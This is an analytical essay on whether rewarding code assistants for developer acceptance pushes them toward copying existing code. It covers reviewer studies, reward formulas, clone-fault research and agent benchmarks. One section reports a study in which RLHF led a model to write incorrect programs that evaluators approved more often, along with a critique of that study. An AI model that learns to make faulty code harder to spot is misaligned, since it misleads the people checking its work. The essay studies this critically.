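All the scores come from a single repository, which the researchers chose because it had the most pull requests in their dataset and the analysis took a lot of resources to run. They manually checked only ten samples for moved or renamed functions that PyRef might have missed. The result is a good reason to run the same measurement on more projects, but it doesn't show how much agents duplicate code in general.

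Huang and colleagues studied reviewers' reactions in the larger set of pull requests. They removed comments by bots and ran the rest through a language model that scores text for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutrality. Neutral comments were the most common on both agents' and people's pull requests. Comments on agents' pull requests scored higher than those on people's for neutrality, joy and sadness, and lower for anger, disgust, fear and surprise.

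They think this happens because the code looks plausible and often passes its tests, so reviewers become less careful and don't check whether it repeats existing logic. They also suggest that models trained on human preferences may learn to write superficially helpful code, but they don't test this.

Emotion is a weak measure of approval, however. A reviewer can reject a change politely or merge it with a complaint, and people may see no point in getting angry at a bot. The emotion model was trained on general English and could easily misclassify technical discussion.

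More importantly, the paper doesn't report whether the pull requests with high redundancy scores were the ones that got mild comments, or whether reviewers merged them more often. Comparing the scores with merge decisions in crewAI would test the blind spot much better.

### When reviewers do see past the change

Some reviewers do notice missed reuse. In one pull request that Farrag studied, an agent had edited `swapParent.ts`, and the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in a file the agent hadn't touched. A comment like this would have prevented the copied price rule in the online shop.

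Farrag matched the names in review comments on agents' pull requests against the files and functions in the repository, and found that 6.5% of the comments named something that already existed outside the change. When he looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched, so coincidence explains little of the result.

In a validation sample, about 82% of the comments the method flagged on agents' pull requests were flagged correctly, but it found only 59% of the comments it should have found. Correcting for both kinds of error would put the true share at roughly 9%, though this estimate depends on a small number of missed comments. In about two thirds of the confirmed cases on agents' pull requests, the reviewer directed the contributor to the existing item, for example to reuse, follow or update it. In the rest, the reviewer only mentioned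 it.

We can't tell from these numbers how often reviewers catch duplicates, because a duplicate that nobody notices gets no comment and never enters the data. The same 6.5% could occur if reviewers caught half of all duplicates or one in fifty. The sample also includes only pull requests on which somebody started a review discussion. Farrag cites another study in which the median pull request had no inline review comments.

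Farrag found no sign that people who work on a project point to its existing code more often than outsiders do when reviewing agents' pull requests. The odds were 0.89 times as high for insiders, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 1.17. Insiders may not remember much more of a large codebase than other reviewers do, but GitHub's labels for who belongs to a project are also quite crude.

The study doesn't settle whether reviewers check agents' code less carefully than people's, because its main comparison between the two covers only the trend with repository size. It is evidence that reviewers sometimes look beyond the changed code, but not that they rarely miss duplicates.

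### What happens when training rewards approval

People already overlook faults in code, and training on their approval could make this worse if it taught a model to write code whose faults are harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility with programming problems and reading-comprehension questions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training a model on people's judgements.

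For the programming test, the researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model and a set of difficult problems with an average of 34 tests each. In a pilot study, people usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests of their own. The researchers had too few human judgements to train on directly, so they gave the model a reward of 1 for passing the two simplest tests of each problem and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgements.

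Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on inputs they chose, and earned more for correct judgements.

Training the model raised the share of its programs that students approved by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. The students approved 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the extra approvals.

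After training, the wrong programs contained fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which is the most relevant detail for code reuse. In one example, the original model put its logic in a function called `check`, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained model instead wrote nested loops and conditions with no helper functions. The evaluators had to rely on their own tests, all of which the program passed.

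This is some evidence that rewarding what people check can make code less modular. But the problems were self-contained puzzles with no codebase to reuse functions from, and the comparison of helper functions covers only incorrect programs.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll criticize the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined its code and found that in 86% to 88% of cases in the reading task, the model saw a shortened story that didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

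Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two versions of the reading experiment with a newer model, full stories and a few other changes, but without human evaluators. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had hardly improved in the original study. Wen and colleagues told them that the original study limited information on purpose, because real evaluators often can't read everything either.

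Nobody reran the programming experiment, but it has a similar flaw. The training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the model to write dense code, which would explain the missing helper functions even if human approval had no effect. The increase in approved wrong programs is therefore suggestive at best, and I put even less weight on the change in modularity.

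The critics don't dispute the general risk. Acceptance is feedback from users, and the critics note that training on such feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products. They consider that this differs in an important way from training on the judgements of paid annotators.

### What acceptance measures well

Acceptance measures something developers value. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) compared 2,047 Copilot users' survey answers with records of how they used the tool. The survey had 12 statements about productivity, including "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot". Of all the usage measures, acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with the average answer, at 0.24.

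It predicted the answers better than several measures of whether accepted code remained unchanged or mostly unchanged after intervals of 30 seconds to 10 minutes. Measures taken after shorter intervals were generally better predictors than those taken after longer ones.

GitHub has a commercial interest in this result, but it is plausible, because a developer who keeps getting suggestions they want will feel more productive. The correlation is modest, though, and squaring it shows that acceptance rates account for only about 6% of the variation in the answers. And the survey measured how productive people felt, which may have little to do with how easy their code will be to change next year.

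A measure can work for comparing users and still be bad for choosing code. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance from the reactions of 535 Microsoft programmers to about 169,000 Copilot suggestions. They then took correct solutions to 164 short Python problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and used the model to score the pieces.

When the file already contained at least one line of the solution, the piece with the highest predicted acceptance was often a tiny fragment. It fell within the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 of the problems, and it was just the first token in at least 40. The predictor was trained only on suggestions that Copilot showed, which may have been short. Still, although every piece came from a correct solution, the one with the highest predicted acceptance was often useless on its own.

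Acceptance is a good measure of whether a suggestion fits what the developer wants at that moment. It can also reflect how well the suggestion fits the rest of the codebase, but only as far as the developer knows that code. The developer who wrote the helper `parse_amount` last week would probably reject a copy of it, while a new colleague would probably accept one. Both are giving honest feedback, but a company that trains on it can't tell from the log which developer knew about the helper.

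## Would an acceptance reward favour copying over abstraction?

An acceptance reward can favour either copying or reuse, depending on what it counts. Small changes to the reward formula can switch which one it favours, even when developers make the same choices.

### The cost that the reward leaves out

Cursor's simplified reward averages *p* − 0.25 for a suggestion with acceptance probability *p*. It is fixed once the developer accepts or rejects the suggestion, so it doesn't change if the code later needs a week of repairs.

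A fuller value would subtract the later cost:

*V* = *p* − 0.25 − *p* Σₜ *γ*ᵗ E[*C*ₜ]

Here *C*ₜ is the extra work that the accepted code causes *t* months later, in the same units as the reward. It is negative if the code saves work. The sum is multiplied by *p* because a rejected suggestion causes no later work. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes work count for less the later it occurs. Training on acceptance alone amounts to setting every *C*ₜ to zero.

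Even a careful account of a suggestion's value can stop too early. Mozannar and colleagues define it as the time the suggestion saves. They start with the time a programmer would need to write the code unaided, then subtract any waiting time and the expected time with the suggestion:

E[verifying] + P(accept) × E[editing] + P(reject) × E[writing]

The editing and writing times include any further suggestions, so the definition covers knock-on effects within the task. It would miss the online shop's pricing error, which appeared six months later. The researchers couldn't estimate even this. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in verification time, so they used the predicted chance of acceptance instead.

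Penalising later problems in the reward would achieve little if training discounted them too steeply. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, trained a system for ordinary text with a discount factor of 0.99 per keystroke. If a code assistant used the same factor per suggestion, a problem that appeared 500 suggestions later would count for 0.7% of its full weight (0.99⁵⁰⁰). The Microsoft programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' data saw about 316 suggestions each in two weeks, so they would reach 500 in just over three weeks. De Moor and colleagues ask what time frame JetBrains should use to measure the effects of its tools, but do not answer.

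### Three suggestions with invented numbers

Suppose the shop's `parse_amount` handles currency symbols, negative amounts and several number formats, so that writing the logic from scratch takes 400 characters, while a call to the helper takes 40. Extraction means adding a new 400-character shared function, then replacing the versions in `refunds.py` and `payroll.py` with calls to it. The acceptance probabilities below are invented.

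| Suggestion | Chance of acceptance | Average reward (*p* − 0.25) | Expected accepted characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 45% | 0.20 | 180 |
| Call to the helper | 60% | 0.35 | 24 |
| Extraction, first edit only | 30% | 0.05 | 120 |

For the same developer behaviour, a reward that counts acceptance events is higher for the call, but a reward that counts accepted characters is higher for the copy (180 versus 24).

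The call's lead in the third column depends on the assumption that developers accept it more often than the copy. This is plausible because 400 characters contain more to object to than 40, but the evidence is mixed. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful difference in length between accepted and rejected suggestions, among about 66,000 shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. If developers accepted the copy 65% of the time, it would score higher than the call on both measures.

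Counting later work could reverse the ranking by characters. If the call causes no extra work, the copy ranks below it once each accepted copy creates more than about 347 characters' worth of later work (180 − 0.45 × 347 ≈ 24). That is less than nine 40-character lines, so even modest repairs would be enough.

### How much should size count?

Jackson and colleagues don't explain how size affects Cursor's real reward, but Chitnis and colleagues publish a formula for text. For a suggestion of *L* characters, the average reward is

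*L*(*p* − *α*) − *β*

*α* is the effort of reading a character relative to writing one, and *β* is a fixed penalty for the distraction. With the default values (*α* ≈ 0.08, *β* ≈ 0.12), the copy scores 149 and the call 21. With *α* at 0.25 and no fixed penalty, the formula is Cursor's simplified reward multiplied by length, and the copy still scores higher, at 80 to 14. The call overtakes it only when *α* is above about 0.43, which penalises long rejected suggestions very heavily.

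Chitnis and colleagues also tested the formula on nine people typing sentences. The time people spent on a suggestion didn't grow with its length, which implies *α* should be zero. A zero *α* would favour the copy even more, but the result probably doesn't carry over to code. People can take in the end of a familiar sentence at a glance, but they have to read 400 characters of parsing logic.

Some measures combine how often suggestions are accepted with how much code is accepted. *NES* (2025), which describes a system for next-edit suggestions, multiplies its acceptance rate of about 24% by the average number of lines accepted each time, 1.84, to get an "equivalent" rate of 43%. The researchers do this because their system makes suggestions more often than the tools they compare it with. If the same calculation were used to reward individual suggestions, a ten-line copy accepted 45% of the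 time would score 450%, while a one-line call accepted 60% of the time would score 60%.

### Credit for linked edits

The first edit of the extraction earns only 0.05 because developers often reject it. Most of its benefit comes from the edits that follow. Suppose developers accept each follow-up edit 80% of the time once they reach it, and a rejection ends the sequence. Each follow-up then earns 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 when it appears. If the first edit gets credit for both, its average reward is

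0.05 + 0.30 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.55 ≈ 0.35

Extraction previously ranked last and now ties with the call. Discounting reduces the credit, and in this example extraction beats copying only if *γ* is above about 0.61 per edit. Training on each suggestion separately means *γ* = 0, so the model would learn to prefer the copy.

Looking ahead made little difference in Chitnis and colleagues' autocomplete experiments. The best near-sighted and far-sighted policies they calculated for 500 common words disagreed in at most about 2% of situations. Far-sighted training clearly helped one algorithm, but only after they raised the penalty for long wrong suggestions and trained it for four times as long. Looking ahead should help more with refactoring, because an autocompleted word is useful by itself and the first step of an extraction often isn't.

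The assistant also has to find the follow-up edits. *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits via Interleaving Neural-based Induction and Tool-based Deduction* (2026) describes TRACE, which combines a neural model with the editor's tools for tracking how code is connected. In a comparison with Cursor, 38% of the edits that users accepted from TRACE were in another file, against 9% for Cursor. The two tools had similar acceptance rates, so this fourfold difference would barely have been reflected in the rate alone. In late 2025, GitHub still listed next-edit suggestions across several files as future work. If an assistant offered the two follow-ups only one time in ten, extraction would earn about 0.08 in the example, well below the copy.

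A reward that counts characters can favour either the copy or the extraction, depending on whether it includes deletions. Each follow-up removes a 400-character copy and adds a 40-character call. If only added characters count, the whole extraction has an expected score of 137, below the copy's 180. The score rises to 310 if deleted characters also count, as deleted lines do in JetBrains' usage statistics. A reward based only on added text would undervalue the main benefit of the refactoring, which is removing two copies.

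Shared credit can also help the copy. Mozannar and colleagues argue that a system seeking acceptances would do better to split a long suggestion and show it line by line. Suppose the copy has ten lines, and developers accept the first line 45% of the time and each later line 90% of the time if they have accepted all the previous ones. If every acceptance counts, the copy earns about 2.9 on average, several times as much as the call. A fair comparison would also credit the call for whatever the developer accepts in the time it saves, but a reward that covers only linked edits would leave that out.

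A reward for one part of a suggestion can also reinforce the rest. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) describes training a model to complete one line at a time. The model often wrote several lines or a large part of a file, and the reward for a correct first line reinforced everything after it. The researchers call this reward leakage and stopped it with a reward based on length. An acceptance reward could have the same effect when a developer accepts a ten-line suggestion because the first two lines look right.

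### When the model doesn't know about the helper

The example so far assumes the model can write the correct call. If it has to guess the helper's name, it will sometimes invent a function that doesn't exist. Suppose developers accept correct calls 60% of the time and always reject invented ones. The call is then accepted more often than the copy, at 45%, only if the model gets the name right more than 75% of the time (0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45).

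*Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion* (2020) cites research that found variable and function names to be the main source of unpredictability in code. To write a copy of `parse_amount`, a model mostly has to predict standard operations it has seen many times, but to call the function it has to predict the name this shop chose.

*RepoCoder* (2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on calls to functions that other files in the repository also used. The model exactly reproduced the original code 34% of the time when it had only the current file, and 56% of the time with real examples of the same call in the prompt. Current models are far more capable, and an agent can search for the function, but no model can reliably name a private function it has no information about.

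Missing information also weakens the training itself. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries. If the model chooses between a copy and a call, and writes the call with probability *π*, a simple policy gradient pushes it toward the call with a strength of

*π*(1 − *π*) × (reward for the call − reward for the copy)

With the rewards in the example, the push is 0.0375 when the model writes each version half the time. It is 250 times weaker when the model writes the call once in a thousand attempts. The copy still gets a higher reward than showing nothing, so training would reinforce copying even though developers would prefer the call.

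### Could copies make later suggestions easier to accept?

Copying might also raise the acceptance rate of a model's later suggestions. Duplicates make a codebase more repetitive, repetitive code is easier to predict, and developers may accept more of the resulting suggestions.

The middle step has decent evidence behind it. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found that code is more repetitive than English and that syntax alone doesn't explain the difference. RepoCoder searches the repository for code that resembles the unfinished lines and adds it to the prompt. One such search raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's exact matches on single lines from 41% to 55%. The gains tended to be larger in repositories with more duplicated lines, but the comparison covered only eight repositories, and two with similar amounts of duplication had quite different gains.

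The closest evidence on acceptance comes from GitHub (2023). When Copilot began to search a developer's open files for code that matched the text around the cursor, acceptance rose by a relative 5%. Even poor matches were better than none. This shows that developers accept more suggestions when the model has more context, but it doesn't show that they accept more because the project contains more copies.

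Jiang and colleagues' data do not support a simple link between repetition and acceptance, because accepted suggestions were not meaningfully more similar to the preceding code in the file than rejected ones. However, their measure did not cover other files, where the original of a duplicate would often be.

Calls to shared functions are repetitive too. If twenty files call `parse_amount`, the twenty-first call is easy to predict. RepoCoder's first search raised exact matches on function calls from 34% to 48%, about the same gain as for ordinary lines. Copies can also become misleading when people change only some of them. Most of the failures examined in the RepoCoder paper came from misleading examples, such as the same function taking different parameters in different files.

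None of these studies measured whether adding duplicates to a project raises later acceptance in that project. The loop is a conjecture, and it's unclear whether it would favour copies over calls to shared code.

Even if the loop exists, training might not teach a model to exploit it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied systems that can improve their scores by making their own future inputs easier to predict. In one test, the best immediate prediction was always zero, but a wrong prediction made the next round easier. Under ordinary training, which used only the current error, the system learned to predict zero. When the researchers added an outer process that repeatedly copied the best performers, the system often learned to make the wrong prediction.

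By analogy, rewarding each suggestion separately gives the model no incentive to make the codebase more predictable. A company that chooses between models by their acceptance rates could reward this, but only if the effect appeared during the release test. Colleagues in different test groups also often share a repository, so the rival model would benefit from the same copies. Deliberate selection for repetition therefore seems unlikely. The loop could still operate as a side effect if the model copied code for another reason, such as a reward for length.

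Suggestions influence later ones within a session. De Moor and colleagues set their trigger model to block about 20% of completions, but the number generated per user fell by only 13.8%, because users changed how they worked and created more opportunities for them. It is unknown whether such effects last for months.

### Would experienced developers push the other way?

Developers who know the codebase should reject more duplicates, and their rejections would count against copying. The evidence for this is indirect. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examined how developers respond to review comments written by agents. Core developers wrote 72% of the responses that rejected a comment because the code was an intentional design decision, but only 48% of those that rejected a comment as incorrect. This suggests that people who know a project better use that knowledge to reject advice, but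 the study covered comments on code and didn't test whether anyone spotted a duplicate.

User reviews are even less conclusive. In *“My productivity is boosted, but ...”* (2025), eight complaints concerned redundant or incomplete output, but that category doesn't separate copies of existing functions from other problems. One reviewer liked "not having to type every single repetitive function out". Farrag found that project insiders were no more likely than outsiders to point to existing code, which also counts against a strong effect.

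The effect of experienced developers depends on how many of them know the particular helper. Suppose those who know it accept the copy 10% of the time and the call 90%, while everyone else accepts the copy 60% of the time and the call 47%. If 30% of developers know the helper, the average acceptance rates are the 45% for the copy and 60% for the call used above. If fewer than about 14% know it, the copy is accepted more often than the call.

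However, the model can learn to suggest different code to different developers. Its prompt may include open files or recent edits, and a developer who knows `parse_amount` is more likely to have used it recently. The model could then learn to suggest the call to that developer and the copy to a colleague who has never opened `money.py`. The first developer's rejections would do little to prevent duplicates in the colleague's code.

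## When does duplicated code harm a codebase?

In 1974, Meir Lehman and László Belady began to describe how software keeps changing while people use it, in what became Lehman's laws of software evolution. The laws are generalisations from the histories of large programs, so they are looser than laws of physics. One is that developers must keep adapting a program used in the real world, or it becomes less and less satisfactory. Another is that a program's complexity grows as it changes, unless somebody works to reduce it.

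Lehman made an exception for programs with an exact and permanent specification. The rule for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers will never change, so ten copies of it could stay in a codebase for decades without causing trouble. The online shop's rule for reading money amounts depends on what suppliers send, so somebody will eventually have to change it.

Duplicated code adds complexity because each copy is another place to check when a rule changes. But a shared function also becomes more complex if it gains a new option for every caller.

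### Changes that miss a copy

The main danger of a clone is that somebody fixes one copy and forgets another. In *Do Code Clones Matter?*, Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2009) looked for such cases in five production systems: three C# systems at a reinsurance company, a 17-year-old Cobol system at a life insurer, and an open-source Java tool.

The detector searched for passages of at least ten statements (20 in Cobol) that matched apart from names, values and a few edited statements. Developers of each system then examined the groups whose copies differed and decided whether each difference was intentional and, if not, whether it was a fault.

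The detector found about 1,427 groups of clones, and 724 of them contained differences. Developers called 203 of these unintentional and identified 107 faults among them. So roughly half of the unintentional differences were faults, and about 7.5% of all clone groups contained a fault. Seventeen of the faults could crash the system or lose data, 44 caused other behaviour that users could see, and 46 were invisible to users. In one pair of nearly identical Java functions, somebody had added a check for missing data to only one of them, so the other could crash.

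When developers were unsure, the researchers counted the difference as intentional and harmless, so they may have missed some faults. They found an average of 48 faults per 1,000 inconsistent lines, and compared this with a typical range of 0.1 to 50 per 1,000 lines of software in general. That comparison is weak because they counted only the lines on which copies differed, and a fix missing from one copy will always be on one of those lines.

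The published share of inconsistencies that were unintentional was 10% for the Cobol system and 29% to 37% for the others, but the real gap is probably smaller. Developers rated only 68 of the Cobol system's 151 inconsistent groups, and the 10% appears to be 15 divided by 151. Dividing by 68 gives 22%. The system's maintainers explained the lower rate by saying that copying is so common in Cobol that they routinely search for duplicates.

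*On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016) also suggests that it helps to know where the copies are. In three Java systems at one company, 17% of Type 3 clones contained faults. But developers changed most of these clones at the same time, and they fixed half of the faults consistently across the copies. In two cases, there were signs that they knew about the clones.

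This is a reason to worry more about clones from code assistants. Someone who copies and pastes code has seen the original, while a developer who accepts a generated copy may not know the original exists. Research on human copying could therefore understate the risk, although none of these studies tested that.

### Why most bugs don't involve clones

Rahman, Bird and Devanbu (2010) found in *Clones: What is that Smell?* that cloned code doesn't turn up often in bug fixes, which suggests that missed copies don't cause a large share of all bugs. They ran a clone detector on monthly snapshots of four open-source C projects (the Apache web server, the image editor Gimp, the email client Evolution and the file manager Nautilus) and linked 4,743 bugs to the changes that fixed them. They treated the existing lines that each fix altered as the buggy code.

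In all four projects, buggy code contained a smaller share of clones than the project as a whole. At least 80% of bugs in three of the projects, and close to 80% in Gimp, involved no cloned code, but this isn't very informative by itself because clones made up only 8% to 22% of the code on average.

Clone groups with more than three copies also had fewer buggy lines, relative to their size, than smaller groups. One group in Gimp had 27 copies, each in a different file, and none of the 50 bugs that developers fixed in those files involved the copied code. The researchers suggest that programmers tend to copy code that is already well written.

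However, Rahman, Bird and Devanbu's method would miss many of the faults that Juergens and colleagues found. A developer fixes a missing check by adding lines, and the method ignored added lines because these couldn't have caused the bug. Their detector also required copies to be almost identical, so a copy might no longer count as a clone once somebody had fixed the other one. With a looser definition of similarity, the gap between buggy code and the rest of the project narrowed, though it remained statistically significant. Juergens and colleagues also had developers inspect code for faults that nobody had reported, which a bug database wouldn't contain.

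A copy of an existing helper will usually be in a different file from the original. In a longer version of their study with the same title, Rahman, Bird and Devanbu (2012) found little evidence that clones spread across files or directories were more prone to defects than clones in one place, even though a copy in a different file ought to be easier to forget. They also found that bugs with a lot of cloned code didn't take disproportionate effort to fix.

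These results make it unlikely that clones are a leading cause of bugs in ordinary projects. They don't show that adding more clones would be safe, because people chose which code to copy in the projects studied, and a model that learned to duplicate whatever it was asked for would copy different code.

### Does cloned code change more often?

Other researchers have counted changes instead of bugs, assuming that code which changes more often takes more work to maintain. Krinke (2008), in *Is Cloned Code More Stable than Non-cloned Code?*, followed five systems for 200 weeks. Deletions of clones had the largest effect on the results, and when deletions were left out, cloned code was generally more stable than other code. *Cloned code: stable code* (2012) came to a similar conclusion for open-source, industrial and academic systems, but found that stability varied by type of clone, by project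 and over time.

Code may look stable only because somebody forgot to fix it. In the online shop, `parse_amount` and its copy both needed the repair, but only `parse_amount` got it, so the pair looks more stable than if both had been fixed. A reward for code that survives unchanged would likewise count the missed repair as a success.

An earlier study by Krinke found that only about half of clone groups changed consistently, and that few of the rest became consistent again later. Developers may have had good reasons to let those copies diverge, or they may have forgotten about them. Because counting changes can't show which, Juergens and colleagues asked the developers.

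The answer also depends heavily on how researchers measure stability. In *Is Cloned Code Really Stable?*, Mondal, Rahman and colleagues (2018) applied eight published measures to the same 12 systems, using two clone detectors and analysing clone types separately. Cloned code was often but not always less stable than other code across the 480 comparisons.

They also repeated the earlier studies on the same projects. For FreeCol, an open-source game, they got opposite results from two measures using the same detector and 6,000 revisions. Methods that contained cloned code were almost three times as likely to change as methods that didn't. But within the partly cloned methods, cloned code made up an average of 21% of the code and received only 11% of the changes. Both can be true if developers mostly edit the code around a copied passage.

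The results also depend on the clone detector. On one measure, how widely changes are scattered across the code, clones were less stable in eight of the 12 systems with one detector and in ten with the other. The second detector can't find Type 3 clones, so a study that relies on it leaves them out.

Type 1 and Type 3 clones were less stable than Type 2 clones. Clones in Java and C were less stable than clones in C#, and the C# clones often changed less than other code. With only four systems per language, the differences between languages could easily be due to the particular projects.

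Even the period a study covers can affect its conclusion. In another study, Krinke compared when cloned and non-cloned lines had last changed, and concluded that cloned code was more stable. When Mondal and colleagues repeated the comparison with later versions of two of the projects, the cloned lines had changed more recently in both, by about three months in one and seven weeks in the other.

A company therefore can't use this research to set a fixed penalty per clone in a training reward, because the harm varies from copy to copy, and some copies probably do more good than harm.

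### When copying is the better choice

The work of merging copies may be wasted if the copies soon diverge. In 2005, Kim and co-authors traced groups of clones through the histories of two Java projects. Many clones soon disappeared or diverged. Many of the long-lived ones were hard to merge because Java had no convenient way to express what they shared. Juergens and colleagues consider the projects too small to be representative.

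*Evaluating Code Clone Genealogies at Release Level* (2010) covers 17 open-source systems in four languages. Most clone groups either stayed the same from release to release or changed consistently, which suggests that developers often manage their copies well enough.

Kapser and Godfrey (2008), in *“Cloning considered harmful” considered harmful*, went further and argued that copying is often good design. They randomly sampled clones from Apache and the spreadsheet program Gnumeric, using two minimum clone lengths. One of them judged whether each clone was good or harmful for the project overall.

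| Sample | Clones judged | Good | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache, at least 30 tokens | 59 | 71% | 14% |
| Apache, at least 60 tokens | 93 | 42% | 39% |
| Gnumeric, at least 30 tokens | 70 | 33% | 57% |
| Gnumeric, at least 60 tokens | 71 | 46% | 42% |

The remaining clones were neither good nor harmful. For the last sample, the paper reports that 57% of clones were good, but its counts of good clones across the different kinds add up to 33 out of 71, or 46%. The 57% figure seems to include eight neutral clones by mistake.

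These percentages are the opinion of one person, who had a thesis to defend. The differences between kinds of clone are more useful. When somebody had copied code and adapted it to a new purpose, the judge rated the result good in 46 of 61 cases, usually because a shared version would have been harder to understand. When the copies differed only in details such as names, the judge rated them harmful in 57 of 79 cases, usually because a simple shared function could have replaced them.

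Twelve of the harmful clones in Apache were copies of one of two routines for allocating memory. One routine checked that the memory pool existed but not that the allocation had worked, and the other checked the allocation but not the pool. Each copy therefore had incomplete error handling, and a proper fix would have to change all of them.

Device drivers are a better use of copying. Linux developers adapted a driver for one disk controller by copying its file, first for Atari hardware and then for Sun's. They could change the new driver without retesting the old one on hardware they might not own. They also noted in each copy which file it came from, so anyone fixing a bug could find the related drivers.

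Had they put all the hardware into one driver, they might have created what programmers call a wrong abstraction, a shared piece of code whose users don't really need the same thing. The shop could make this mistake as well. Suppose refunds start to arrive in cents, and the payroll provider puts the minus sign after the number. If everybody has to use the same helper, it might end up like this:

```python
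def parse_amount(text, decimal_comma=False,
                 in_cents=False, trailing_minus=False):
    ...
```

Three yes-or-no options give eight combinations. The shop never uses most of them, but somebody may still have to understand them. A change made for payroll can now break refunds. Separate functions would be longer in total, but a developer could change one without reading or testing the others.

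Kapser and Godfrey cite a study of a web application in which removing duplicates made the code much smaller, but a single change then required testing a far larger part of the system. They also cite Cordy, who reports that financial institutions often copy code on purpose because an error in shared code could cost far more than maintaining an extra copy.

Researchers have studied wrong abstractions less than clones, probably partly because tools can search for copies but can't easily detect one function that should have been two. The lack of data isn't evidence that wrong abstractions are rare.

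Godfrey and Kapser (2021), in *Sometimes, cloning is a sound design decision!*, still hold that before removing a clone, people should consider why the developer made it, how risky it is and what could reduce the risk. This is good advice, but much of it assumes that a developer chose to clone the code. If an assistant writes a second `parse_amount` because the first was missing from its context, nobody has considered whether to duplicate the function, and there will be no comment pointing to the original.

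The argument against premature abstraction is also weaker when the helper already exists, because the developer doesn't have to design a shared function and guess what its future callers will need. They only have to check that the helper does the right job now, and they can still write a separate version later if the needs diverge.

### Should the shop share its money parser?

The choice comes down to which kind of change is more likely. Suppose *k* places need the same logic today. Sharing it is cheaper than keeping *k* copies if

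*s*(*k* − 1)[(1 − *q*)*e* + *qL*] > *A* + *dD*

The left side is the extra work and harm caused by copies. *s* is the expected number of future changes that every copy needs, *e* is the work of updating one more copy, *q* is the chance of missing that copy, and *L* is the harm if that happens. The right side is the work of sharing. *A* is the work of finding or creating the shared function, *d* is the expected number of changes that only some callers need, and *D* is the extra work of making such a change in shared code.

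The shop parses amounts in four places: `money.py`, `orders.py`, `refunds.py` and `payroll.py`. Suppose updating a copy takes 15 minutes, a developer who updates one copy misses each of the other three 30% of the time, and each missed copy leads to 20 hours of correcting invoices. With these invented numbers, one change that applies everywhere takes 18.5 hours longer on average with copies than with a shared function. If creating the shared function takes an hour, and it adds four hours to each change that only some callers need, sharing saves time unless there are at least five of those changes.

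If developers never missed a copy, the same change would take only 45 extra minutes, and creating the function wouldn't be worth the hour. Most of the harm in this example comes from copies that developers miss. This fits the reports that developers who know about their clones manage them fairly well.

Kapser and Godfrey judge which changes are likely by asking whether the copies depend on the same requirements. They give parsing data and converting it to another type as examples of logic whose copies usually have to change together. Copies that connect to different outside systems, such as databases, may not have to, because each system changes on its own schedule.

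By this test, the shop should share the rule for reading a given format but shouldn't assume that every supplier uses the same one. The repair described earlier makes one function accept both "1,250.00" and "1.250,00". That works for these two amounts but not for "1.250", which means 1,250 to the German supplier and 1.25 to an American one. The text alone isn't enough to determine which amount is meant. A safer design has one shared parser for each format and requires each import to specify which parser to use.

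When the assistant suggests code for `orders.py`, calling the existing helper is better if the supplier uses the format that the helper handles. Copying the helper saves the developer little and risks another missed repair. Extracting a function from `refunds.py` and `payroll.py` is worthwhile only if those files receive the same kind of amount. A copy is fine for a script that imports one old price list and that the shop will delete next week.

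An acceptance reward doesn't depend on any of these conditions, so excessive copying is only part of the problem. A reward that penalised every duplicate would sometimes lead the model to write the function with three options.

### Does duplication still matter if agents maintain the code?

Agents reduce the formula's *e*, the work of updating each copy, because they can search a whole repository and edit twenty copies in a few minutes. This may soon make duplicates less of a burden. But most of the harm in the shop's example came from the copy that nobody found, and an agent that searches only by name would miss it too.

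Agents also make code easier to share, since they can extract a function or split one that has too many options, so the work they save doesn't clearly favour either duplication or sharing. Duplication will do less harm if agents become much better than people at finding every copy, but it could do more if they write new copies faster than anyone keeps track of them.

In May 2026, Trivedi and Schmitt tested a broader version of the question in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* They built six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair had the same architecture, dependencies and outward behaviour, but one had many more violations of SonarQube's rules. SonarQube is a code-quality analysis tool.

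For three pairs, agents made clean code worse by copying logic, moving the contents of helpers back into their callers and adding dead code. For the other three, agents cleaned up messy code. The researchers used tests to check that behaviour stayed the same.

They then wrote 33 tasks, each describing what the program should do without mentioning files or functions. The agent Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted every task ten times on each version, for 660 trials in total. Hidden tests checked the results from outside the program, for example through a command line or web interface.

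The agent did about equally well on both versions, passing 91.3% of tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens, and it went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. Agents average about 4 million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, a common test of coding agents, so a 7% reduction there would be roughly 280,000 tokens per task.

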